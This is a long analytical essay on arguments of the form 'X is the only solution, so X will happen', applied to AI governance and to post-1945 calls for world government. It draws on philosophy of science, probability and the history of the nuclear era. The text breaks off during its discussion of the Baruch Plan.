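# "The only possible solution, therefore inevitable": assessing the argument in AI strategy

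## How the argument works and which premise it leaves out

An only-solution argument moves from "X is the only thing that would solve this problem" to "X will happen", or to "X must be done". Writers have argued this way about nuclear war, food supplies, shared land and, more recently, how to manage the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend, and current methods are imperfect. Suppose a strategist believes that one badly aligned superintelligence could kill everyone, and that only a single authority with power over every country could keep all developers from building one. The strategist concludes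 that such an authority will come into being.

### The missing premise

In steps, the argument runs:

1. The problem is grave.
2. Nothing except X would solve it.
3. So X will happen.

Step 2 is the exclusivity premise, and step 3 is a predictive conclusion that does not follow. If only X would solve the problem, then either X happens or the problem remains, and the premises so far give no reason to expect one more than the other. To reach step 3, the strategist has to add a success premise, the claim that people will solve the problem. The argument is then valid. Writers often leave this premise unstated, perhaps because it feels too obvious or too hopeful to state, but it can be false, just as a patient whose only hope is a transplant may die waiting for one.

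The seriousness of the problem cannot replace the success premise, because how bad failure would be is a separate question from how likely it is. Seriousness can be indirect evidence for the premise, since serious problems attract money and talent. But the strategist then has to explain how the money and talent would lead to X, and the people affected by a serious problem sometimes cannot solve it.

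### Bounds on the probabilities

Few forecasters claim certainty, so the argument is more useful in terms of probability. Let S be the event that people solve the problem. If S requires X, then every course of events that contains S also contains X, and therefore

P(S) ≤ P(X).

Under this inequality, someone who gives S a probability of 70% must give X at least 70%. It also means that someone who gives X only 10% on other grounds, for instance because states rarely surrender their sovereignty, can give S at most 10%.

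X may also happen and fail, because exclusivity makes X necessary for a solution but doesn't guarantee that it is sufficient. A world authority might form and then miss a hidden project, or its own officials might build the dangerous system. Since S requires X, P(S) = P(X) × P(S given X). If the authority would have an 80% chance of preventing the catastrophe, a forecaster who gives S 70% must give X 87.5%, and a forecaster who gives X 10% must give S 8%.

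Doubt about exclusivity loosens both bounds. Suppose a forecaster allows a 20% chance that some other way would work, including an unconceived alternative (a workable option that nobody in the discussion has thought of yet). The lower bound on X then falls from 70% to 50%, because up to 20 points of S could come without X. For the forecaster who gives X 10%, the upper bound on S rises from 10% to 30%. Since a fairly small doubt moves both bounds by 20 points, a good deal depends on how well people can judge that nothing else would work.

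It is inconsistent to believe all three of the following: that a world authority (X) is necessary for survival (S), that S is likely, and that X is unlikely. A strategist who thinks the authority is necessary and survival is likely has to expect the authority to be established. One who thinks the authority is necessary but unlikely has to expect disaster. One who thinks survival is likely and the authority unlikely has to believe that there is some other way to survive, even if they can't name it.

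Logic does not determine which belief to give up, but it is sensible to give up the one with the weakest independent support. For S, that support might be a record of how often people have solved similar problems. For X, it might be the history of comparable undertakings, or what the governments concerned stand to gain and lose. The estimates must be independent. If a strategist arrived at 70% for S by assuming that governments will do whatever survival requires, that figure already assumes a high probability for X, and deriving X from it adds no information.

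This is also why an optimist and a pessimist can accept the same exclusivity premise. Both may agree that only a world authority would prevent catastrophe, while the optimist expects the authority to form and the pessimist expects the catastrophe. Evidence that the premise is true would not settle their disagreement.

### Forecasts, demands and dates

Many only-solution arguments have a prescriptive conclusion, that X ought to be done, and don't predict that it will be. A doctor who tells a patient that surgery is the only hope is not predicting that the patient will consent. The prescriptive version doesn't need the success premise, and its advocates may think X improbable, which is often why they advocate it. It does need a value judgment that X, with its side effects and chance of failure, is better than living with the problem. Someone who fears a world tyranny more than a rogue AI can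 accept that only a world authority would stop the AI and still oppose creating one.

"There must be a world authority" can be a demand or a prediction, and a writer can shift from one to the other within a paragraph without changing the wording. A critic can refute the prediction by showing that the states involved have no motive to create such an authority. That finding doesn't refute the demand, but it does affect what a single person or company should do, because a step that works only if everyone takes it may achieve nothing when one party takes it alone.

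Predictions also differ in whether they include a date. No observation on a particular day can count against "X will happen eventually", because X could still happen later. For this reason, Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, replaces "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, made a related complaint about Marxist writers who held that every institution in capitalist society serves the interests of capitalism. He wrote that they protected the claim by manipulating the time perspective. A defender who can choose any period can usually find one over which the institution looks useful to capitalism.

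A grave problem normally has a deadline, so it is of little help to know only that X will happen eventually. Suppose that X has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. Given unlimited time, X is practically certain, but the chance that it happens within twenty years is about one in three. If there is also a 3% yearly chance of the catastrophe that X would prevent, the chance that X happens first is about 40%. Someone could therefore be right that X would happen eventually if the world lasted, and still be wrong to expect it.

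### The older debate about needs and functions

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers and social scientists argued over a closely related inference called functional explanation, which explains something by what it does for a larger whole. For example, some held that religion exists to sustain the moral foundations of society, or that the state exists to coordinate the activities of a complex society. Both accounts use a need to explain why the thing that meets it exists.

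The philosopher Carl Hempel laid out the logic in 1959. As Cummins (1975) reports in *Functional Analysis*, Hempel's schema has three premises and a conclusion:

- A system functions adequately at a certain time, in a certain setting.
- It functions adequately in that setting only if a certain condition holds.
- If a given trait were present, the condition would hold as an effect.
- Hence the trait is present.

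If the system is an animal, the condition might be that blood carries nutrients to the tissues and removes waste, and the trait would be a beating heart. Hempel pointed out that the conclusion does not follow, because a different trait, which philosophers call a functional equivalent, might satisfy the same condition. Strengthening the third premise to say that the condition would hold *only* if the trait were present makes the argument valid, but Hempel rejected this repair because the stronger premise is typically false. For example, surgeons have implanted artificial pumps that can keep blood moving. A functional argument therefore tends to be either invalid or dependent on a false premise.

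The stronger premise is the same as the exclusivity premise, and the claim that the system functions adequately is the success premise. But Hempel's biologist can see that a living animal functions, while a forecaster cannot observe in advance that humanity will come safely through the arrival of superintelligence. An only-solution forecast therefore has the problem of equivalents that Hempel identified, plus an uncertainty about success that his examples did not have.

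Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, defended the stronger premise with the example of chlorophyll, which as far as anyone knew was necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. Cummins objected that the premise fails in other cases. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but a person with a healthy right kidney can do without the left one. Restricting the premise to normal circumstances does not help, since people normally have two kidneys. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that the difficulty also affects etiological accounts in biology, which explain a trait through its history, because a trait's function cannot by itself explain why that trait is common and some equivalent is not.

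Cummins also raised an objection that is less damaging to forecasts. He distinguished inferring that a thing is present from explaining why it is there. An observer can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a botanist who sees photosynthesis may infer chlorophyll, because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of what the botanist sees. A forecaster needs only the inference, but has not yet observed the effect on which to base it.

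Two essays in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986) extend the dispute to social science. In one, Elster argues that for a need to bring about its own fulfilment, there would have to be a feedback loop in which behaviour has consequences that keep similar behaviour going later. He calls functionalism "naive" when it only points to a benefit. The benefit might be an accident, or some other factor might produce both the behaviour and the benefit.

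Elster illustrates this with labour-saving inventions. When wages rise, these inventions reduce the demand for workers and so hold wages down. A Marxist account explains the inventions by this benefit to capital. Elster replies that there are only individual capitalists, not a collective actor "with eyes that see and hands that move", and that nobody has suggested they met and chose a direction for technology as a class. He adds that the account neglects the many needs of capital that go unmet. This second objection also weighs heavily against only-solution forecasts, because a list of needs that were met is persuasive only beside a list of those that were not, and people rarely compile the second list.

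G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended functional explanation in Marx, agreed that a need by itself explains nothing. In an essay first published in 1978, he imagines ten godless communities, each close to falling apart for lack of a religion. A prophet visits all ten. One community accepts his teaching and survives, and the other nine perish. The survivors needed a religion, but they took this one up because they liked the prophet's looks. Cohen concludes that it always takes further evidence to show that something exists because it is needed.

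Cohen disagreed with Elster about what that evidence must include. He held that an investigator can know *that* a need explains an outcome before knowing *how*. Someone ignorant of oxygen can still be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. Someone who knows nothing of genetics but finds that insects regularly become resistant to the pesticides around them will reasonably conclude that the resistance develops because it protects them. A pattern justifies the conclusion, as in another of Cohen's examples, where the factories in an industry grow larger when, and only when, greater size would cut costs.

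Elster conceded that this is hard to fault in principle, but he raised three practical objections. First, the important cases offer too few instances to support a general law. The rise of capitalism, for example, seems to be the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. Second, it is very difficult to establish when an arrangement has become the best one available. Third, researchers would do better to look for the mechanism than to collect more confirming cases. Harold Kincaid has since argued that some standard objections to functional explanation in the social sciences are mistaken, and has discussed what might count as evidence for such explanations.

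Who was right matters little for forecasting. Even Cohen's more permissive standard requires a record showing that X appears when it is needed and doesn't appear when it isn't. Forecasts about AI mostly concern things that have never happened, such as a world government. No such record exists for those things, so a forecaster can appeal only to the mechanism.

### How a need can lead to its fulfilment

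The most obvious mechanism is deliberate pursuit. In Cohen's factory example, managers learn that larger plants would cut costs and build them because they want the savings. The need has its effect through what people believe about it. Cummins makes the same point about designed objects. A part is there because the designer believed it would do a certain job, whether or not it does. A mistaken belief in a need can therefore have a large effect by this route, and a real need has none unless someone recognises it.

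Deliberate pursuit is credible when the people who feel the need can identify X, have the power to carry it out and would gain from doing so. It is much less credible when everyone benefits but the burden falls on whoever acts. Each AI developer might prefer that all developers slow down, but still prefer to continue while the others slow down. "Humanity needs X" then has the same defect that Elster found in "capital needs X", unless some body can act for humanity. If X is the creation of such a body, the forecaster cannot assume that one already exists.

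Competitive selection needs no foresight. Cohen supposes that some firms build larger plants for prestige, or drift into it. If size cuts costs, the large firms outlast the small ones, and the industry ends up with large plants that nobody chose in order to save money. This works only if there are many competitors that differ from one another, the failures disappear, and the conditions that reward the trait hold steady long enough. Elster doubted that social life often satisfies the last requirement. Institutions adapt to surroundings that keep changing, and a process without foresight can only fit them to current conditions.

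Selection has a more basic limit when the problem concerns the whole world. There is only one human civilisation, so selection cannot eliminate badly organised civilisations and leave better ones. Selection does act on companies and states, but it favours whatever helps them against their rivals. If caution is slow and expensive, selection can favour reckless developers and push the world away from the solution it needs.

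Imitation lies between the two. One party finds something that works, or fails visibly, and others who see this change what they do. In Cohen's account of the rise of capitalism, for example, landowners borrowed from merchants in an increasingly commercial economy, and those who could not repay lost their estates. Others feared the same fate and began to run their land on capitalist lines. Imitation is credible where failures are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from, and where copying is easy. If the first failure kills everyone, no one is left to learn from it, though imitation may still spread a precaution that one country or company has already tried with success.

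The mechanisms can combine. Cohen thought plants might first grow larger by unplanned drift, and managers might later notice the savings and speed up the process. But a forecaster who relies on a combination has to say which mechanism operates at each stage and whether the slowest will finish in time.

Some authors do supply a mechanism. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, partly because increasingly destructive weapons make a single worldwide monopoly on legitimate force necessary. That part of his case has the only-solution form, but he also described a process that would bring a world state about. In his account, states, like individuals, struggle to have others recognise their basic rights, and this drives them towards shared institutions, which then reinforce themselves. Dillon Stone Tatum, writing for E-International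 Relations in *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, replies that self-reinforcing processes cannot support such a prediction. They explain in hindsight why an institution lasted, but a chance event can move history onto a different path, which may then reinforce itself just as strongly. His example of a lasting path is the QWERTY keyboard, which he says remains in use despite more efficient layouts because too many people have learned it.

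Tatum goes too far in concluding that forecasts of history's destination are impossible. Chance events make an outcome less likely, but an outcome with several strong causes may still be likely. The objection does succeed against the word "inevitable", because one large enough shock could prevent the outcome. For an only-solution argument, that shock could be the war that the world state would prevent, since the war might come first. If Tatum's description of the keyboard is right, it also shows that people can know of a better arrangement, have it available and still not adopt it.

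### Reasoning from survival

One variant of the argument is that if anyone is alive a century from now, X must have happened, since nothing else could have saved them. But people might also survive because the danger never materialised or because they stayed lucky, so even this conditional claim needs the further premise that nobody survives that long with the problem unsolved.

If the premise holds, the probability of X given survival is 100%, whether the probability of X itself is 90% or 1%. Before the prophet came, all ten of Cohen's communities had the same need for a religion, but only one of them acquired it. A traveller who arrived after the collapse would find that every surviving community had a religion, and might wrongly conclude that communities in such need always acquire one.

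A strategist may still plan as if X will happen, reasoning that nothing useful can be done in the futures where it does not. That can be a reasonable way to allocate effort if the exclusivity premise is sound. But a strategist who gave X a 10% chance before adopting the plan should still give it 10% afterwards, apart from any effect the plan itself has on that chance.

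## How well people judge that there is no alternative

The exclusivity premise is a factual claim, and people who assert it have usually looked for another solution and found none. How persuasive that is depends on how well they searched. Philosophers of science have studied this question closely because physicists face a version of it. String theory is a candidate for a single theory of all the forces of nature, but current experiments are far from able to detect its distinctive effects. Many of its supporters trust it partly because they have found no other theory that does the same job.

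### The No Alternatives Argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether scientists may become more confident in a theory because they have searched hard for a rival and failed. They do not conclude that no rival exists. They argue that the failure is evidence, in the sense that learning of it should raise the probability of the theory. Their model has four variables:

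- T: whether the theory agrees with all observations, past and future.
- Y: the number of alternatives. A rival counts if it meets the same theoretical requirements, fits the existing data and makes different predictions about some future experiments.
- D: difficulty, which covers how hard the problem is, how clever the scientists are, and what computing power, experiments and mathematics they have.
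- F: the scientists have looked for an alternative and have not found one.

The number of alternatives affects both T and F, while difficulty affects only F. A failed search suggests that there are few alternatives, and if there are few, it is more likely that the scientists have already hit on an adequate theory. The model needs five assumptions:

1. Someone who already knew the number of alternatives would learn nothing further about the theory from the failed search.
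2. The number of alternatives and the difficulty of finding them are independent.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and more difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both of which the scientist thinks possible, such that the smaller one makes failure strictly more likely (at some level of difficulty) and also makes the theory strictly more likely to be adequate.

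These assumptions imply that P(T given F) > P(T). For every pair of possible numbers of alternatives, the proof multiplies the difference in the theory's chance of being adequate by the difference in the chance of a failed search. Under assumptions 3 and 4, the two differences never have opposite signs, so no product is negative. Under assumption 5, at least one product is positive. A second theorem extends the result to people who suspect, but are not certain, that there are infinitely many alternatives.

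An exclusivity premise is the claim that Y = 0. A strategist defending it needs only the first step of this argument, that a failed search makes small values of Y more probable, and not the further step from few alternatives to a true theory.

### What a failed search is worth

The theorem guarantees an increase in confidence but not a large one. Suppose a strategist starts with a 20% probability that there is no alternative to X, and then a search fails. If no alternative exists, the search was bound to fail. If one exists, suppose the search would have missed it half the time. By Bayes' rule,

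P(no alternative given failure) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

If the searchers were a few like-minded people who would have missed an existing alternative 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 22%, so the strategist's estimate has barely risen from 20%. It would reach 90% only if the search would have missed an existing alternative less than 3% of the time.

Further searches help if they are independent. A second one with a 50% miss rate would raise the strategist's confidence from 33% to 50%, and a third would raise it to 67%. But a second team that has read the first team's papers and shares its assumptions will tend to overlook the same things, so ten such teams may provide little more evidence than one.

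In practice nobody knows the miss rate, and a failed search is also evidence that it is high. Suppose the strategist thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case a search would miss an existing alternative 10% of the time, or hard, in which case it would miss one 90% of the time. The failed search raises the probability that there is no alternative from 20% to 33%, as before, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 77%. The odds that there is no alternative double, while the odds that the problem is hard more than triple.

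Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure to find an alternative may confirm the theory less strongly than it confirms that the problem is "too complicated for our current science". They offer no general rule for which gains more support, because that depends on the starting probabilities and on how one measures support. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) concedes that the argument cannot be significant on its own, because the scientists may not have been "diligent or clever enough".

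His remedy is to look at a field's track record. If its theories have usually passed their tests when nobody could find a rival, a real scarcity of alternatives can explain that success, but scientists' inability to think of them cannot. His strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. From the 1980s physicists were confident that nothing else could account for the data, and in 2012 an experiment found a Higgs boson. But they claimed only that some version of the mechanism had to be right, and left open which one. A strategist can similarly be more confident that some form of international agreement is necessary than that a particular treaty is.

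Strategic claims have no such record. Dawid and colleagues observe that philosophers cannot quantify the strength of a no-alternatives argument, because nobody has tested philosophical theories against experience. In this respect, predictions about superintelligence are closer to philosophy than to particle physics.

### Objections from philosophers and physicists

Tushar Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, points out that a proof that the argument provides some confirmation leaves open whether the amount is negligible. He also argues that the effect becomes significant only if one tunes the starting probabilities for the number of alternatives implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary starting probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. That reply may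 work for particle physics, but it again depends on a record of success, so it does little to help someone arguing about an unprecedented technology.

Even in physics, the record is open to dispute. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects that general relativity, presumably one of the past successes, is an awkward example because Einstein checked his ideas against the observed motion of Mercury as he developed them, and rival theories already existed. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, argues that besides listing successes, a historian would have to show that the lack of alternatives was the main reason people backed those theories, and that theories backed for the same reason rarely failed.

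A more basic objection concerns the fourth and fifth assumptions. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, asks why the probability of a theory should depend on how many rivals it has. He thinks the only defenses are to trust the scientists' authority or to treat theories like lottery tickets, and that neither would persuade a skeptic. He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which imply some background claim. When the first hypothesis is ruled out, the background claim becomes less likely, and he concludes that the other four that imply it should become less likely too, even though they have fewer rivals. This seems to count the same evidence twice. The background claim became less likely only because the first hypothesis was ruled out, and ordinary conditioning, which already accounts for that, raises each of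 the nine remaining hypotheses from 10% to about 11%. He is right, though, that why an alternative was ruled out can affect how likely the others are. In any case, the objection is to inferring that a theory is true because it has few alternatives, and an exclusivity premise does not need that inference.

Oriti's own main criticism is more damaging to strategists. He works on quantum gravity, where several approaches compete, and he denies that a research community ever has only one idea. He says people without experimental results conclude that there is no alternative in two ways. They may define the problem so that only one candidate qualifies, for instance by requiring a theory of quantum gravity to unify all the forces as well. Or they may dismiss rivals as underdeveloped, even though those rivals have received far less time, money and labor. In both cases the conclusion rests on an earlier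 judgment, and that judgment is what needs examining. He also warns that the argument reinforces itself, since a consensus that nothing else is promising discourages the work that might show otherwise.

Both routes are easy to follow in AI strategy. If the problem is to guarantee that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, very few proposals qualify, and perhaps none that leave national governments independent. Many more qualify if the problem is to make it unlikely that anyone builds one in the next thirty years. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, however, Dawid (2020) argues that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programs.

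Missing evidence can also mislead when people count it on one side only. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) uses the same mathematics to show that a lack of good arguments for a claim can be a reason to doubt it. The paper adds that someone who notices the missing arguments for a claim but ignores the missing arguments against it has usually left out relevant evidence. A strategist who says that nobody has found a workable alternative to a world authority should therefore also ask whether anybody has found a workable way to create such an authority.

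### Where plans differ from theories

Plans can often be combined, whereas theories that predict different results for the same experiment can't both be true. A strategist who has rejected every plan on a list may therefore still not have rejected the combinations. Ten measures can form 1,023 different packages, and considering each measure separately covers only ten of them.

The difference matters most when each measure solves only part of the problem. Suppose a solution has to cut the yearly risk of a disaster by 80%, and three measures would each cut it by half. None of them is enough alone. If they work independently, the three together leave one-eighth of the original risk, a cut of 87.5%, which is enough. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the combination does worse, so the strategist has to examine how the measures interact as well as how strong each one is.

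Unlike the truth of a theory, the success of a plan can depend on when it is tried. A plan that would fail this year may succeed in ten years, when the tools are better or a hostile government has left office. There may therefore be no alternative now but several later, so a measure that only buys time can be valuable even if it doesn't solve the problem.

Finally, a plan can be good enough despite some failures, unlike a theory, which a single observation may refute. A plan to reduce deaths from fire can succeed even if some houses still burn. Someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the exclusivity premise may be true at one level of risk and false at another.

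### Unconceived alternatives in the history of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists are poor at identifying all the possible explanations. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he describes how scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and later scientists accepted a different one that nobody had conceived of at the time, though the earlier evidence had supported it about as well. Many of his examples come from theories of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

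Even if Stanford is right, ruling out rival theories is still useful. When evidence counts against one theory, the probability it loses goes to the others, including a catch-all category for theories nobody has proposed. But if the catch-all starts with a large share of the probability, ruling out the known rivals will not make the remaining theory nearly certain, because the same evidence may not count against the unproposed theories.

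One of the main replies to Stanford is that modern science differs too much from the science in his examples. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach notes that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent, while most of the famous overthrown theories are old. Others point to better methods and instruments. Stanford answers that professional training, peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists less willing to explore unusual ideas, even as their numbers grew.

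The reply is fairly persuasive for mature sciences, where thousands of people have tested the central theories in many independent ways. Far fewer people have worked on AI strategy, and for far less time, and they have few chances to learn that an option they rejected would have worked. In these respects, AI strategy is more like the study of heredity in Darwin's day than like modern chemistry.

### Experiments on missing possibilities

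Psychologists have measured a related weakness using fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use them to estimate the risks of complex systems. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches.

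Other participants saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. The causes on those branches still existed, so the cases that belonged to them should have moved to "all other problems", but most of those cases did not.

| Tree that participants saw | Cases that belonged in "all other problems" | Cases that participants put there |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | – | 7.8 |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 46.8 | 14.0 |
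| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 61.1 | 22.7 |

The middle column shows the total that people who saw the full tree assigned to the missing branches and the catch-all. In the second row, 39 cases should have moved to the catch-all, but only about 6 did. When the researchers asked people to consider how complete the tree was, the catch-all grew but remained too small. Experienced mechanics did better than students, but their catch-all still rose only about half as much as it should have.

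Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that people do not move all of the missing probability to the catch-all, and tested three explanations. People might fail to think of causes that are not in front of them. They might be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under one of the remaining branches, as when someone counts an ignition fault as an engine problem. Or they might trust that whoever drew the tree had made it complete. Failing to think of causes mattered most, and uncertainty about where they belong added to the effect. To the extent that people only refiled causes, the small catch-all exaggerates their error.

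A more general account came from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. On this theory, the judged probability of description A as against description B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A), the support for A, is the strength of the evidence that A brings to mind. Spelling out what a description includes usually increases its support. For example, people tend to find "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" more probable than "death in an accident", although the two cover the same deaths. In one study, participants put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The effect was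 weaker when people estimated how many cases out of a large number would be of each kind.

People judging the exclusivity premise compare a vivid description, "X is the only way", with a vague one, "something else would work". If support theory is right, they will give the vague one too little weight until someone spells it out. But Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that spelling out a category can lower its judged probability if the examples are atypical. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. In the same way, a strategist who illustrates "other solutions" with two eccentric schemes may leave readers more convinced that there are none.

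These experiments are only a partial guide to strategy. Participants spent minutes on the task and had no stake in the answer, while strategists may spend years, which should reduce simple forgetting. But the missing branches were causes that any mechanic would recognize when reminded of them, whereas a strategist may be missing options that no one has thought of.

### Five kinds of alternative to look for

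People underrate options that nobody has spelled out, so it helps to search for alternatives by category. Five kinds are especially easy to miss because the way a problem is usually stated tends to exclude them.

The first is a combination of partial measures. Deaths per mile driven fell over the twentieth century through seat belts, better roads, safer cars, drunk-driving laws and faster emergency care, none of which would have been enough alone. Someone looking for a single solution will reject each of these in turn.

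Another option is to delay or forgo the technology that creates the problem. In 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, so Americans did not have to decide how to live with that aircraft's sonic booms. People who work on a technology are likely to leave this option out because they assume the technology will arrive. Whether anyone could enforce a delay varies from case to case.

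Someone else might do the job. People who say "only we can do this" often compare their doing it with nobody doing it, when they should compare it with the next most capable actor doing it. In the 1890s American fire insurers began to pay for safety tests of electrical equipment, which one might have expected the government to do. If the substitute would be slower or less careful, the argument is then about how much worse it would be, rather than whether a solution exists.

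People may also be able to keep the problem at a tolerable level without eliminating it. No country has eliminated influenza or earthquakes, but vaccines and building codes keep the damage within limits that societies accept. This option is unavailable if the first failure would kill everyone, so a strategist who excludes it must show that the danger has no survivable forms.

Finally, some other change may remove the problem. In the early 1950s hospitals needed iron lungs to keep paralyzed polio patients breathing, and a planner could have concluded that only more machines would save patients in the next epidemic. The polio vaccine of 1955 removed most of the need for iron lungs. Changes like this are the hardest to foresee, because they often come from people who are working on something else.

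### When doubt goes too far

People can also give unconceived alternatives too much weight. A critic can always say that somebody may think of another option, and because this can almost never be disproved, it can be raised against a sound elimination as easily as against a careless one. Oriti wants scientists to produce many more rival theories, but he takes it for granted that merely possible alternatives exist and gives them little weight. He holds that an alternative becomes a reason for caution only after people have developed it to some extent. In 2011, for example, it was logically possible that an unknown mechanism played the role of the Higgs, but the physicists who paid this possibility little attention were right.

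An elimination deserves more trust when it rests on a reason that covers a whole class of options. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out every perpetual motion machine, including those nobody has designed. Similarly, a strategist who can show that every possible plan must do a certain thing, and that only X does it, has a much stronger case than one who has rejected a list of alternatives one by one.

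An alternative also has to be found and used in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unconceived alternative exists and, if it does, a 25% chance that someone will find it and put it into practice before the deadline. The chance that such an alternative brings success is then 5%. For the forecaster who gives success a 70% chance, the lower bound on the probability of X therefore falls to 65% rather than 50%.

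Support theory also predicts that people can overestimate the alternatives. A critic who splits "something else" into ten plausible-sounding schemes can make the whole category seem more likely than it is, and if each scheme gets its own estimate, the total may exceed 100%. It is better to ask who would carry out the alternative, how much of the problem it would deal with, and by when. A critic who has no answer can still reserve some probability for unknown alternatives, but the amount should depend on how many people have searched, how independently they worked, and how likely they were to miss an alternative that existed.

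## World government as the only escape from nuclear war

After 1945 many scientists, writers and politicians argued that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. No such government exists, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Few arguments that something is the only possible solution have been tested for so long.

The idea spread quickly. The Nation's *Atom Bomb*, published twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, was subtitled "One World or None". That October, Albert Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Campaigners founded the United World Federalists in 1947, and two years later more than a hundred members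 of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation a goal of American foreign policy. The movement lost most of its support after the Korean War began in 1950.

### Who predicted it and who only demanded it

Einstein came closest to a real prediction. In an Atlantic Monthly article reprinted in newspapers as *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945), he wrote that wars are inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations exist. (Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the article.) Einstein thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but would not end civilization. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and hand over all their armed forces to it, starting from a constitution drafted by the Soviets. If they could not agree, he expected a world government anyway, because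 war would eventually leave one power ruling the rest. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he called world government "certain to come in time" and said the question was how much would be lost in reaching it.

This forecast doesn't depend on the success premise. Einstein expected a world government whether or not people avoided war, because he thought the great powers would otherwise fight until one was left. That outcome requires both a war and a winner. He gave no date, so nothing that has happened since strictly refutes him. But he also wrote, wrongly so far, that people had to act quickly to avert war and that those who favored gradual steps were helping to bring it on.

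Einstein also dismissed treaties, the main alternative. Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)* (2017) quotes his view that nations would give treaties only "lip service" while they considered atomic weapons vital to their security.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing his first essay on the bomb when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki. In the text edited by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote that "either war or civilization must end", and that ending war would take an international authority with sole power to make atomic bombs. But he called this "Utopian", because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons. He thought America could use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, but doubted that it would. His remaining hope was that one power would dominate the world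 after the next war.

Russell later put a date on it in an essay that appeared in German as *Der Weg zum Weltstaat*. He gave three possible outcomes by the end of the twentieth century: human extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons. This forecast of "this or destruction" failed, since the century ended with none of the three. The English version, from around 1950, includes the exception "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", but the actual outcome was mostly an uneasy peace among armed states, which people had already foreseen.

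Russell continued to accept the exclusivity premise. In 1952 he wrote that "only one thing can make world peace secure" (quoted in BRS Quarterly), and in *Has man a future?* Russell (1961) still argued that humanity's survival depended on a world government. But he did not predict that there would be one. In his autobiography, he called it "the supreme question" whether a world government would come in time (quoted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes 366*).

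*One World or None* was also the title of a best-selling 1946 book by Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Leo Szilard and other scientists, along with the columnist Walter Lippmann and an air force general. The scientists explained that bombs would become plentiful, that there was no good defense against them and that other countries would soon build their own. The title is an ultimatum that leaves open which of the two the world will get. The contributors meant different things by "one world". Szilard asked whether an inspection system could prevent an arms race, while Lippmann wanted a world law that would bind individuals as well as governments. The phrase covered everything from inspections to a world state, which makes it easier to believe that "one world" is the only way to avoid nuclear war.

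Some people disagreed at the time. In *The Atomic Issue*, written in October 1945, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr asked whether the bomb would hasten world government. He answered that nobody who avoided wishful thinking could be very hopeful, since two or three great powers ran the world and did not trust one another. Burnham (1947), in *The Struggle for the World*, agreed that a world federation was essential but thought it was not yet possible. He saw "only two real alternatives", a communist conquest of the world or a world order under American leadership, neither of which happened.

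### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried a limited version of the idea. In March 1946 a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous kind of atomic plant. Inspectors might struggle to tell a peaceful national program from a military one, but if the agency alone could run such plants, the discovery of one run by anyone else would itself be a warning.

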